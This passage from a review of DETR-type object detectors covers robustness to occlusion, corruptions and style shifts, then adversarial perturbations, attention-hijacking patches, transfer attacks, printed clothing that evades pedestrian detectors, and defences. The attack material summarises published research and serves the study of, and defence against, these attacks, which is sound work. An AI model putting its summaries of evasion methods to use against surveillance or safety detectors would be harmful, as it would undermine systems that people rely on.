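Gains on COCO that don't carry over to COCO-O lower effective robustness by definition. DETR gained 1.5 points on COCO in its last 200 epochs. If none of that gain carried over, it would lower DETR's effective robustness by 0.45 × 1.5 ≈ 0.7 points, half of its gap to Faster R-CNN. Training length can't be the whole explanation, though, because Deformable DETR needs only a tenth as many epochs and still has an effective robustness of −1.5.

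### Hidden parts of the image

DETR's attention across the whole image should help it recognise partly hidden objects. Zou and colleagues tested the idea by dividing each image into a 10-by-10 grid and blacking out randomly chosen cells. They repeated the experiment four times. These are the AP scores:

| Share of the image hidden | DETR | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 34.2 | 30.4 | 29.9 |
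| 40% | 16.1 | 13.7 | 13.2 |
| 60% | 4.2 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| 80% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

DETR is ahead until most of the image is hidden, and Zou and colleagues conclude that it resists this kind of information loss well. But the table doesn't include scores for the complete images, so DETR may be ahead only because it was more accurate to begin with. When 60% of the image is hidden, DETR keeps 12% of the AP it had at 20%, YOLOv5 keeps 13% and Faster R-CNN 9%, so by this measure DETR withstands occlusion no better than YOLOv5.

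The test used COCO128, which Ultralytics' *COCO128 Dataset* page describes as the first 128 images of COCO's 2017 training set. Detectors trained on COCO have therefore already been trained on these images, up to 500 times in DETR's case, so the results may partly reflect how well each one memorized them. With only 128 images, a few objects can also change a rare class's score. Black squares are also a poor imitation of real occlusion, such as when one person stands in front of another and the detector has to separate them.

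Zou and colleagues also hid only the most informative parts of objects. In their example images, DETR still found a potted plant and a vase with 20% of these parts hidden, while the other two detectors found only one of the objects. All three failed when 40% or more of these parts were hidden.

The same study also tested the models on 128 COCO validation images with stickers of random size and position pasted on. YOLOv5 scored 54.8, DETR 51.2 and Faster R-CNN 49.5. Again, there are no scores for the untouched images. In one example, DETR labelled a sticker a person with 96% confidence. Stickers away from other objects did not affect the detection of those objects, but overlapping stickers could make it less accurate.

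### One dominant query

Zou and colleagues also counted how many of DETR's confident detections (score above 0.8) on COCO's validation images came from each of its 100 queries. If all queries contributed equally, each would produce 1%. In both versions they tested, one query produced about 7.5% (query 71 with a ResNet-50 backbone and query 68 with ResNet-101).

Discarding this query's predictions lowered the AP of the ResNet-101 model from 43.5 to 36.7, a loss of 6.8 points or 16%, even though the query makes less than a tenth of the confident detections. The loss is probably disproportionate because AP gives each of the 80 classes equal weight. The query mostly detects medium and large objects near the centre of the image, and it makes a large share of the detections of airplanes, trains, cats and bears. Missing many of the bears lowers AP as much as missing the same share of the people,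 who are far more common.

The other 99 queries had learned to leave certain objects to the dominant one, and the trained model had no chance to adapt after that query was removed. This experiment therefore doesn't show that DETR depends on a single query in a way that other detectors could avoid. Zou and colleagues report no comparable result for an ordinary query. They also suggest that the imbalance makes DETR easier to attack and slows its training, but they have direct evidence only on training. When they fine-tuned DETR on PASCAL VOC, the dominant query received much larger gradients than any other, and randomly dropping queries lowered the test loss.

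The finding fits the suspicion about learned queries. A query that specialises in large central objects reflects how people compose the photographs in COCO, and it may be less useful on images with a different layout, though neither group tested this.

### Noise, blur and other corruptions

COCO-C, the standard corruption benchmark, adds 15 kinds of artificial damage to COCO images, including noise, blur, snow and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. According to Mao and colleagues, its images differ much less from ordinary COCO images than those in COCO-O do. The FID, which measures the distance between two collections of images, is 41 between COCO and COCO-C and 132 between COCO and COCO-O.

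Zou and colleagues used the same 15 corruptions to compare YOLOv5m with DETR. DETR was more accurate on clean images but generally less accurate on corrupted ones, especially under impulse noise, which replaces random pixels with extreme values. They plot the results without listing the numbers. They attribute the weakness to DETR's activation function, ReLU, but did not train a version with a different one. As noise increased in one picture of a cat, the encoder's attention shrank from the whole cat to the area around a single point.

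YOLOv5's training recipe is another possible explanation. YOLO detectors train on heavily altered images, and Mao and colleagues showed that this makes a related model, YOLOX-S, more robust on COCO-O. Removing mixup, one of these alterations, lowered the model's score from 19.8 to 17.7.

The choice of head has little effect on how much accuracy convolutional detectors keep on COCO-C. In the baseline results of *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), Faster R-CNN, Cascade R-CNN and RetinaNet, all with a ResNet-50 backbone, each keep 47% of their COCO score, while YOLOv5s keeps 50% and YOLOv8s 55%. In calibration tests by Munir and colleagues, Deformable DETR kept 54% of its AP on randomly corrupted images. They corrupted the images differently, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest that detection transformers are unusually fragile.

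Ullah, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *OD-VIRAT*, compared five kinds of detector on images from surveillance cameras mounted high above streets and car parks. They trained each detector on 12,501 such images, starting from pretrained weights. They then tested it on 2,786 images, first clean and then with Gaussian noise, motion blur, snow and elastic transform (a warping of the image) at all five levels. The last column is the corrupted score as a percentage of the clean one:

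| Detector | Backbone | AP, clean | AP, corrupted | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTMDet, large | CSPNeXt | 59.2 | 47.0 | 79% |
| YOLOX, large | CSPDarkNet | 52.9 | 41.1 | 78% |
| RetinaNet | ResNet-101 | 70.8 | 44.8 | 63% |
| DETR | ResNet-101 | 53.3 | 34.3 | 64% |
| Deformable DETR | ResNet-50 | 71.6 | 38.6 | 54% |
| Deformable DETR, two-stage | ResNet-50 | 75.0 | 49.0 | 65% |
| Deformable DETR, two-stage | PVT-Tiny | 68.3 | 40.6 | 59% |

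The two-stage Deformable DETR has the highest AP on both clean and corrupted images, but RTMDet and YOLOX, two fast convolutional detectors, lose much less under corruption. DETR and RetinaNet, which share a backbone but have very different heads, keep almost the same share of their AP. The head does matter within the Deformable DETR family, where the two-stage version keeps 65% of its AP and the basic version keeps 54%. A transformer backbone doesn't guarantee robustness, since PVT-Tiny, which is one, did worse than ResNet-50.

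Elastic transform distorts these results because it moves the objects in the image without moving their annotated boxes, so a detector that outlines the warped object correctly can lose points. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) warn about this mismatch, which is probably worse for the small, distant objects in surveillance images.

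They also found that equal severity levels don't mean equal damage. They measured damage with PSNR, which falls as a degraded image differs more from the original. At level 1, Gaussian blur lowered PSNR to 27.5 decibels in one software library and left the image unchanged in another. In the first library, elastic transform did more damage at level 2 (12.8 decibels) than at level 5 (18.2). Two papers' results can therefore differ because they used different software to produce the corruptions.

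The same group, Becker, Weiss and colleagues, tested RT-DETR and three YOLO models on identical corrupted COCO images in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026). All four lost accuracy at a similar rate as the corruption became more severe. RT-DETR and YOLOv10 work without NMS, while YOLOv9 uses it, so the end-to-end design made no obvious difference.

Other comparisons between transformers and YOLO models point in different directions:

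- *Adversarial Robustness for Deep Learning-based Wildfire Prediction Models* (2024) added noise to whole images of wildfire smoke. At a medium noise level, the large RT-DETR lost 87% of its AP and the smallest YOLOv8 lost 51%. RT-DETR began to mistake the sky for smoke. The study has one model of each type, and they differ greatly in size.
- *Vision-Language Model for Object Detection and Segmentation* (2025) tested detectors that find objects from text descriptions under 15 corruptions. YOLO-World did best on simple scenes, while GroundingDINO, which has a DETR-type decoder, was more robust on the complex scenes of COCO-C.

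Barboza, Castelli and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking ResNet Backbones in RT-DETR*, studied real changes in lighting rather than artificial image damage. They trained RT-DETR from scratch to find coloured balls for robot competitions, using four ResNet backbones of different depths, and tested it on webcam videos in bright and dim light. Nearly all detected balls were labelled with the right colour in both conditions, and lighting mainly affected confidence. Without dropout in training, average confidence fell from 0.87 in bright light to 0.83 in dim light with ResNet-50, rose from 0.80 to 0.86 with ResNet-34, and stayed at 0.82 with ResNet-101. Deeper backbones were not consistently better, but many of these results come from only 17 to 47 detections of each colour, and the task is much easier than COCO.

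### Head, backbone and training data

To find out which part of a detector matters most, Mao and colleagues took Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet and replaced one component at a time. These are some of the results for Faster R-CNN:

| Version | COCO AP | COCO-O AP | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ResNet-50 | 37.4 | 16.4 | −0.4 |
| Most robust of four alternative heads | 40.0 | 18.6 | +0.6 |
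| ResNet-101 backbone | 39.4 | 19.1 | +1.4 |
| Swin-T backbone (transformer) | 42.5 | 21.1 | +1.9 |
| PVTv2-B2 backbone (transformer) | 45.6 | 24.9 | +4.3 |
| ResNet-50 pretrained on more images (ImageNet-21K) | 38.9 | 18.7 | +1.2 |
| Whole detector pretrained on Objects365 | 42.1 | 19.3 | +0.3 |

Replacing the backbone helped most, while the best head added only one point of effective robustness. A new backbone also helped RetinaNet, whose effective robustness rose from +0.2 to +5.1 with PVTv2-B2. The most robust backbones in this test were transformers, so the expectation from image classification that transformers are more robust has better support for backbones than for DETR's encoder and decoder. However, deeper or wider convolutional backbones also helped, and part of the transformers' advantage may come from their size and training.

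Pretraining isn't always beneficial. SwAV, which learns from unlabelled images, raised Faster R-CNN's COCO score to 38.6 but lowered its effective robustness to −1.9, as low as DETR's. Only the way the backbone learned its features had changed.

*Robust Onion* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about backbones for detectors that take text descriptions. Under pixelation, air turbulence and motion blur, the correlation between robustness and model size on COCO was 0.68 to 0.78. In the GLEE framework, the version with a transformer backbone was more robust than the one with a ResNet.

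Large backbones and additional training data change the picture for detection transformers. The table shows results from Mao and colleagues:

| Detector | Backbone | Extra training data | COCO AP | COCO-O AP | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | ResNet-50 | no | 42.0 | 17.1 | −1.8 |
| ViTDet-H | ViT-H | no | 58.7 | 34.3 | +7.9 |
| DyHead | Swin-L | yes | 56.2 | 35.3 | +10.0 |
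| DINO | Swin-L | yes | 58.5 | 42.1 | +15.8 |
| DETA | Swin-L | yes | 62.9 | 48.5 | +20.2 |
| EVA | very large vision transformer | yes | 64.2 | 57.8 | +28.9 |

DINO and DETA, both descendants of DETR, are more robust than DyHead, which has the same backbone and a conventional design. This shows that a DETR-type detector can be very robust, but it doesn't prove that DETR's design helps, because the three detectors may have used different extra data. No detector without extra data had an effective robustness above 7.9.

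The strongest result comes from *DINOv3* (2025), whose backbone several recent real-time detectors use in smaller versions. Its developers attached a DETR-type detector of about 100 million weights to a backbone of 7 billion weights. The detector follows the single-grid design of Lin, Yuan and colleagues, with a separate encoder like the original DETR's. They trained it on Objects365 and then COCO, keeping the backbone frozen. It scored about 66 on COCO and 66.4 on COCO-O, so it was about as accurate on sketches, tattoos and the other unusual styles as on ordinary photographs. Its effective robustness was 36.8.

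The backbone was frozen, so its robustness must come from its own pretraining. The detector on top learned from photographs and still worked on drawings, which suggests that set prediction and learned queries do not greatly hinder detection in unfamiliar images when the features are good enough.

These scores may overstate how well large models handle images that are new to them. Mao and colleagues caution that a detector pretrained on huge collections may have seen such images before. Pretraining on web images probably includes many cartoons and paintings, and perhaps some of the COCO-O images themselves, which also came from the web. This doesn't matter to a user with cartoons to label, but it makes COCO-O a less useful test of these models than of DETR for anyone who wants to know how a detector will perform on a kind of image that nobody has collected yet.

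Most of the differences in these results appear to come from the backbone and its training data. The two are hard to separate because the largest backbones also learn from the most images. Comparing Faster R-CNN with GLIP-T partly separates them, since both use a Swin-T backbone but GLIP-T also learned from image–text pairs. GLIP-T has an effective robustness of +8.1, against +1.9 for Faster R-CNN, though its head is different too. The evidence for an effect of the detection head is that the original DETR scores about two points lower than detectors with the same backbone and similar COCO accuracy. The cause of this deficit is unknown, and the larger transformers show no sign of it.

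### Training methods and warning signals

Users who can't run a giant backbone can change the training images instead. In tests by Mao and colleagues, adding training images redrawn in other styles (stylised augmentation) raised Faster R-CNN's COCO-O score from 16.4 to 20.4 and lowered its COCO score by 0.7 points. This improved its effective robustness about as much as replacing ResNet-50 with PVTv2-B2. *Suppress and Diversify*, a training method designed to make detectors more robust to image corruptions, added 0.5 to 2.2 points on COCO-C, with the largest gain for YOLOv5s. Both results are for detectors other than DETR, so the methods' benefit for detection transformers is unproven. Real-time transformers trained with DEIM already use mosaic and mixup, and the YOLOX result suggests that at least mixup should help them.

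*GramLoop* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) changes only the computation in the trained model. It runs a few layers of a frozen DINOv3 backbone a second time and keeps the new features only where they preserve the relations between image patches. This raised AP on COCO-O by just 0.25 points.

Another option is to detect that an image is degraded and then retake it or switch to a different model. A detector's confidence scores are a poor guide here, because a badly degraded image may produce hardly any detections to average. In their work on self-aware detection, Becker and colleagues use the backbone's features instead:

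1. They attach a small network to several layers of the detector's backbone.
2. They train it on artificially damaged images, so that two different photographs with the same damage get similar vectors.
3. They average the vectors of clean training images to get a reference.
4. For a new image, they measure how far its vector is from the reference and raise a warning above a chosen threshold.

They measured how well this separates clean from degraded COCO images using AUROC, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect separation. With RT-DETR's backbone, the AUROC was 83.9 at the mildest level of damage and 97.1 at the most severe. The best signal based on a detector's own confidence or uncertainty scored 77.7 at the most severe level.

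On real driving images with heavy rain, snow or fog, the scores ranged from 64 to 91, depending on the dataset and the weather, and rose to between 72 and 97 when the training included artificial weather. Detections can still be correct when there is a warning. For example, a detector may still find a large car in light noise. The method concentrates on image quality and does not cover changes of style or subject, so a clean, sharp cartoon could pass without a warning even though detectors often fail on cartoons.

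## Deliberately altered images

An attacker can make a detector fail with very small changes to an image because the changes, unlike rain or poor lighting, are tailored to that detector. Changes chosen to make a model fail are called adversarial perturbations. In *Corrupting Attention*, Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) lowered DETR's AP on COCO from 42.1 to 0.97 with perturbations that are hard to see.

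### What an attacker can change and know

*A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) classifies attacks by, among other things, what the attacker changes and what they know.

A whole-image perturbation changes nearly every pixel slightly. The attacker needs access to the digital file, for example by uploading photographs to a website that screens them automatically. A patch replaces a small region of the image with an arbitrary pattern. People can see the patch, but an attacker can print it and wear it in front of a camera without access to the system behind it.

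A white-box attacker knows the detector's structure and weights and can calculate how each pixel affects the output. A black-box attacker knows neither, but can build the perturbation on a different detector, called a surrogate, and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. Gray-box attackers have partial knowledge, such as the structure but not the training data.

An attacker can alter an image to make a detector miss objects, detect objects that aren't there, mislabel objects or run more slowly. Some attacks slow the detector by making it produce so many boxes that NMS takes much longer. DETR has no NMS and always outputs the same number of predictions, so these attacks can't slow it this way.

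Researchers usually limit a whole-image perturbation by the largest change to any single colour value. Digital images normally store the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255. A bound of 8/255 lets each number move by at most 8 steps, about 3% of the range, so a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. With the values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the rule is:

$$\max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \frac{8}{255}$$

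Here $x_i$ is a colour value in the original image and $x'_i$ is the same value in the altered one. The bound applies to each value separately, so an attacker may change all of the roughly 3 million values in an 800-by-1,280 image. Yahn, Tekin and colleagues (2025) report in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* that their attack altered about 97% of the pixels under this bound, by roughly 4 steps on average. Other studies use bounds of 4/255 or 10/255, so their scores are not directly comparable.

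Changes of this size do little harm when they are random. When Jayasundara and colleagues added random noise within the same bound, DETR still scored 39.9, and DINO with a large Swin backbone (Swin-L) scored 56.2 instead of 56.8. The effects of random changes largely cancel out inside the network, whereas a white-box attacker can choose the direction of all 3 million changes so that their effects add up.

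### Attacks with full knowledge of the model

Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, applied standard attacks from image classification to four versions of DETR (ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 backbones, each with and without the finer DC5 grid). They used COCO's validation images and 1,871 images from KITTI, a driving dataset. A single-step attack lowered the AP of the ResNet-50 version on COCO from 42.0 to 32.7. An attack that adjusts the image over ten steps, within a bound of 10/255, lowered the AP of all four versions to between 8.6 and 9.5 on COCO and between 3.6 and 4.8 on KITTI.

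Later attacks are stronger even though their bound is smaller. Yahn and colleagues attack the detector's predicted boxes and classes, and their method also learns which regions of the image are most vulnerable. Jayasundara and colleagues ignore the predictions and disturb the encoder's attention at the positions inside detected objects. Both use ten steps and a bound of 8/255. The last four detectors in the table are versions of DINO with different backbones:

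| Detector | Ordinary AP | AP, attack on the output | AP, attack on encoder attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 0.97 |
| DETR, ResNet-101 | 43.5 | 5.2 | 0.93 |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 49.2 | 5.3 | 4.18 |
| DINO, ConvNeXt | 55.4 | 3.9 | 3.98 |
| DINO, Swin-L | 56.8 | 7.3 | 4.73 |
| DINO, EVA | 62.1 | 12.2 | 11.56 |

EVA has a backbone with over a billion weights and was among the most robust detectors on COCO-O. It still loses more than 80% of its AP on deliberately altered images, so robustness to unusual styles evidently does not protect a detector from an attacker.

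The last column shows the results of spreading the attention weights evenly over the image. Jayasundara and colleagues also tried reversing the order of the weights, shuffling them, and moving the highest weight to the least relevant position. All four changes left DETR with an AP below 3. On DINO with Swin-L, reversing the order did the most damage (AP 1.44) and shuffling did the least (AP 9.22).

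A detector that withstands one attack may still fail under another. DETA kept an AP of 25.6 under Yahn and colleagues' main attack, by far the highest of the 12 detectors they tested. A variant of that attack, designed to make the detector miss every object, reduced DETA's AP to 3.7.

### How a patch captures attention

Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues explain in *Give Me Your Attention* (2022) how a small patch can affect objects far away from it. Every position in DETR's encoder draws on all the others, and because softmax uses exponentials, one very large dot product can take nearly all the attention weight.

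Suppose a position on a horse has a dot product of 3 with each of the 30 positions on that horse and 0 with the other 970 positions in the image. The 30 horse positions together get 38% of the attention weight. If a patch covers one of the 970 positions off the horse and raises its dot product to 12, that position gets 99% of the weight, and the position on the horse receives almost nothing except information about the patch.

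The patch has to do this to most queries at once, even though they come from different parts of the image. This is feasible because the queries in trained transformers tend to lie close together in one cluster and the keys in another. If the patch moves its key towards the cluster of queries, that key becomes the best match for nearly all of them. Learned matrices that amplify small differences make this easier. In DETR's encoder layers, the largest amplification factor of the combined query and key matrices is about 1.3 before training and between 8 and 50 after.

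Lovisotto and colleagues tested the idea on 100 COCO validation images. They put a 64-by-64-pixel patch, less than 0.64% of the image, near the top left corner and optimised it to make DETR miss objects. They left out boxes that lay mostly on the patch, so the scores reflect its effect on the rest of the image. AP is higher than usual here because the sample is so small:

| DETR version | No patch | Patch that attacks the output | Patch that also attacks attention |
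|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 53.0 | 34.9 | 21.0 |
| ResNet-50, DC5 | 54.3 | 17.7 | 7.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 54.4 | 31.8 | 2.1 |
| ResNet-101, DC5 | 56.7 | 34.7 | 4.2 |

The patch did more damage in every version when it also targeted attention. With ResNet-101, attacking attention alone was as effective as attacking it together with the original target. In tests by Zou and colleagues, randomly placed stickers did not affect the detection of objects they didn't touch, so a test with ordinary stickers can't reveal this weakness.

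The results are for a white-box attacker who optimises a new patch for each image and knows exactly where it will appear, so they do not show that one printed patch would work in every scene.

Deformable attention should resist this attack, because each query reads only a few points and no single position is available to every query. But the sampling points depend on the image, so a patch can redirect them towards another patch. *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches* (2023) reports that patches designed this way reduced Deformable DETR's AP to 0.

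### Is attention a special weakness?

The available evidence suggests that whole-image perturbations damage convolutional detectors about as much as detection transformers. Li, Chen and Hu (2023) made the cleanest comparison in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*. They attacked three detectors with ResNet-50 backbones, giving the attacker full knowledge of the model, 20 steps and a perturbation bound of 4/255. On COCO, Faster R-CNN fell from 40.5 to 0.0 AP, the convolutional FCOS from 41.9 to 0.5, and DN-DETR from 41.4 to 0.1. Yahn and colleagues also ran their attack on three convolutional detectors at 8/255, using PASCAL VOC, and all three ended below 3 AP.

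Jayasundara and colleagues argue that the weakness lies in the attention itself, since four different ways of disturbing it all worked. But the perturbation passes through the backbone before it reaches the encoder, so it may work by corrupting the backbone's features, which then disturbs the attention. Their experiments don't distinguish these explanations, which would take a similar attack on the backbone's features alone. In the ConvNeXt version of DINO, attacking attention was also no better than attacking the output.

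Other evidence suggests that attention is at least closely involved. Yahn and colleagues plotted DETR's encoder attention during their attack. At first, a point on an elephant had high attention weights on the rest of the elephant, but this pattern had disappeared by the eighth step. The pattern survived in the images where the attack failed. Hütten and colleagues found that randomly deleting weights from a trained DETR did the most damage in the encoder's self-attention.

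The evidence that transformers are especially vulnerable is stronger for patches. Lovisotto and colleagues placed a patch covering 0.5% of the image in the top left corner of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Accuracy fell from 80.6% to 49.0% for a ResNet-50 classifier and from 85.0% to 0.1% for ViT-B, a vision transformer. A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 mostly combines neighbouring positions, so a patch in the corner has less influence on how it processes the rest of the image. The researchers note that a patch in the centre could do more harm to a convolutional network, so this test may overstate its robustness.

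Weak attacks can make detection transformers look safer than they are. Nguyen and colleagues tested seven detectors using a method designed for black-box attacks, but with full access to each model and a perturbation bound of 10/255. DETR lost only 8% of its AP, the least of the seven, while a small YOLOv3 lost 43%. Stronger attacks with a smaller bound remove more than 90% of DETR's AP, so the 8% loss reflects the weakness of the method rather than DETR's robustness.

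### Attacks built on a different model

Nazeri and colleagues calculate the transfer rate by dividing the AP that the target loses by the AP that the surrogate loses. If a perturbation lowers the surrogate's AP by 30 points and the target's by 15, the rate is 50%. With the ten-step attack on COCO, the rate between the four versions of DETR was 94% to 109%, so an attacker with any one of them could disable the others.

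On COCO, the transfer rate to Faster R-CNN was 44% to 71%, depending on the attack and the surrogate. They describe this transfer as limited, but the lower rate does not give much protection. Perturbations made with the ten-step attack on the ResNet-50 version of DETR lowered that model's score by 32.5 points and had a transfer rate of 55%, so Faster R-CNN lost about 18 points. The plain version of Faster R-CNN usually scores only about 37.

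On KITTI, the rate was 72% to 106%. These values are high partly because of the measure, since Faster R-CNN started with an AP of 55.3, against 35 to 38 for the DETR versions, and so had more points to lose. Under the ten-step attack built on DETR with ResNet-50, Faster R-CNN lost about 26 points but kept about half of its AP, while DETR kept 12%.

Attacks also transfer between detection transformers with different kinds of attention. Jayasundara and colleagues tested this on DETR and DINO, both with a ResNet-50 backbone. Perturbations built on DETR lowered DINO's AP from 49.2 to 12.2, and those built on DINO lowered DETR's AP from 42.1 to 12.4.

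An attacker who has only older convolutional detectors does less damage. Nguyen and colleagues built perturbations at 10/255 on groups of surrogates and tested them on 26 detectors, using all of COCO's validation images. The table shows the percentage of AP50 that some of the targets lost:

| Target | Random noise | Two surrogates | Four surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 5.3 | 15.1 | 23.3 |
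| DETR, ResNet-50 | 5.5 | 16.6 | 25.5 |
| RTMDet, large | 3.8 | 7.4 | 9.9 |
| Grounding DINO, Swin-B | 2.5 | 4.1 | 6.1 |

The two surrogates were Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, and the larger group added FCOS and SSD, an early single-stage detector. DETR did no better than Faster R-CNN. The newer detectors lost much less AP, but they differ from the surrogates in backbone, training data and training method, so the cause is unclear. The attack was also the weak one used in the white-box test, and a stronger one might transfer better. Accuracy fell most on small objects. With four surrogates, DETR lost 33% of its AP on small objects and 27% on large ones.

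### Patches in the physical world

A printed patch has to keep working despite changes in lighting, distance and camera angle, folds in clothing, and the limits of printer ink. Nguyen and colleagues point out that physical tests are expensive and that the field has no standard benchmark for them.

*AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested printed clothing against pedestrian detectors that use cameras mounted high above the ground. In physical scenes, the clothing hid its wearer from YOLOv5 with a 74.8% success rate and lowered the average confidence from 84% to 39%. This is strong evidence that patches can work in the physical world, at least for one object class and an attacker who has the model.

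Patches can also fool models they were not made for. *Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that patches made for convolutional person detectors also fool vision-transformer classifiers. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) tested patches on three detectors that combine visible and infrared images. A patch optimised on YOLOv8 succeeded against the other two 91% and 59% of the time, so adding an infrared camera does not guarantee safety.

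### Defences and their cost

The main defence is adversarial training, in which the detector trains on perturbed images with the correct labels. Li, Chen and Hu found that the backbone's pretraining is crucial. Earlier work started from an ordinary backbone and used perturbed images only when training the detector. They started from a backbone that had already learned to classify perturbed ImageNet photographs, and then trained the whole detector on perturbed COCO images, with a smaller learning rate for the backbone. These are the AP scores with ResNet-50 and a bound of 4/255:

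| Detector | Undefended, ordinary images | Defended, ordinary images | Defended, attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 40.5 | 29.9 | 14.8 |
| FCOS | 41.9 | 30.5 | 15.5 |
| DN-DETR | 41.4 | 31.8 | 16.8 |

The defence lowers DN-DETR's AP on ordinary images by 9.6 points, almost a quarter. It raises AP under attack from 0.1 to 16.8, which is still poor, and to only 5.3 on small objects. With the same training but an ordinary backbone, DN-DETR scored 28.4 on ordinary images and 11.0 under attack, so the better backbone improves both.

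The choice of detector makes little difference here, while a stronger backbone helps all three. With ConvNeXt-T, their scores under attack rose to between 19.0 and 19.9. Li, Chen and Hu then cut DN-DETR's encoder from six layers to three and used a deeper backbone instead. AP rose slightly, from 34.2 to 34.7 on ordinary images and from 19.9 to 20.3 on attacked ones.

Published claims about defences need checking against strong attacks. Li, Chen and Hu retested a defence called AARD, whose developers had reported an AP50 of 41.5 under attack on PASCAL VOC. When they kept the same bound on the image changes but used smaller attack steps, AP50 was 0.7, below the 1.3 of an undefended detector.

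Adversarial training helps less against patches. In *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space*, it lowered the attack's success rate against YOLOv8 from 78.4% to 52.1%. Two methods that try to clean up the image or its features lowered the rate only to 74.5% and 73.3%.

Adversarial training can also help attackers. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) trained 36 image classifiers this way and found that perturbations built on them transferred better to other models. If the same holds for detectors, publishing the weights of an adversarially trained detector would help attackers build perturbations that fool other detectors.

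None of these defences guarantees anything, because a stronger attack may always exist. Certified defences do, but only for changes to the image within a fixed bound. Nguyen and colleagues describe one for object detection that runs the detector on many randomly perturbed copies of an image and takes the median of the predictions. Small changes to the image shift the median only slowly, so it is possible to prove how far it can move. According to Li, Chen and Hu, such methods work only for very small perturbations. Running the detector many times per image would also make real-time use difficult.

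The coverage guarantees of conformal prediction do not fill this gap, because an attacker chooses images that differ from the calibration images.

### When the attacker does not have the model

For a deployed system with private weights, the white-box scores near zero are a worst case. The transfer results are a better guide, and they depend mainly on how closely the attacker's surrogate resembles the system. If a company uses a public detector unchanged, the attacker effectively has the model. If the company fine-tunes a public detector on its own images, the attacker still has a similar model, and the transfer rates among DETR versions suggest that this could be enough for an attack to work. The tests on COCO used models trained on the same images and classes, so they don't show how much protection fine-tuning adds.

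Choosing an unusual architecture is a weak defence by itself, since about half or more of the damage from attacks on DETR carried over to Faster R-CNN. Nazeri and colleagues suggest combining different kinds of detector, but they did not test this. Attackers can also combine models, and Nguyen and colleagues' perturbations did more damage when built on four surrogate models than on two.

If a system accepts uploaded files, an attacker can alter every pixel, so the operator should test whole-image perturbations. If it receives images only from its own cameras, patches are the more realistic threat. In either case, the operator can generate perturbations using several public detectors, including one with the same backbone, and measure the system's AP on the altered images. Testing with random noise, or with natural corruptions such as blur and snow, would greatly overestimate its robustness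 to deliberate attacks.
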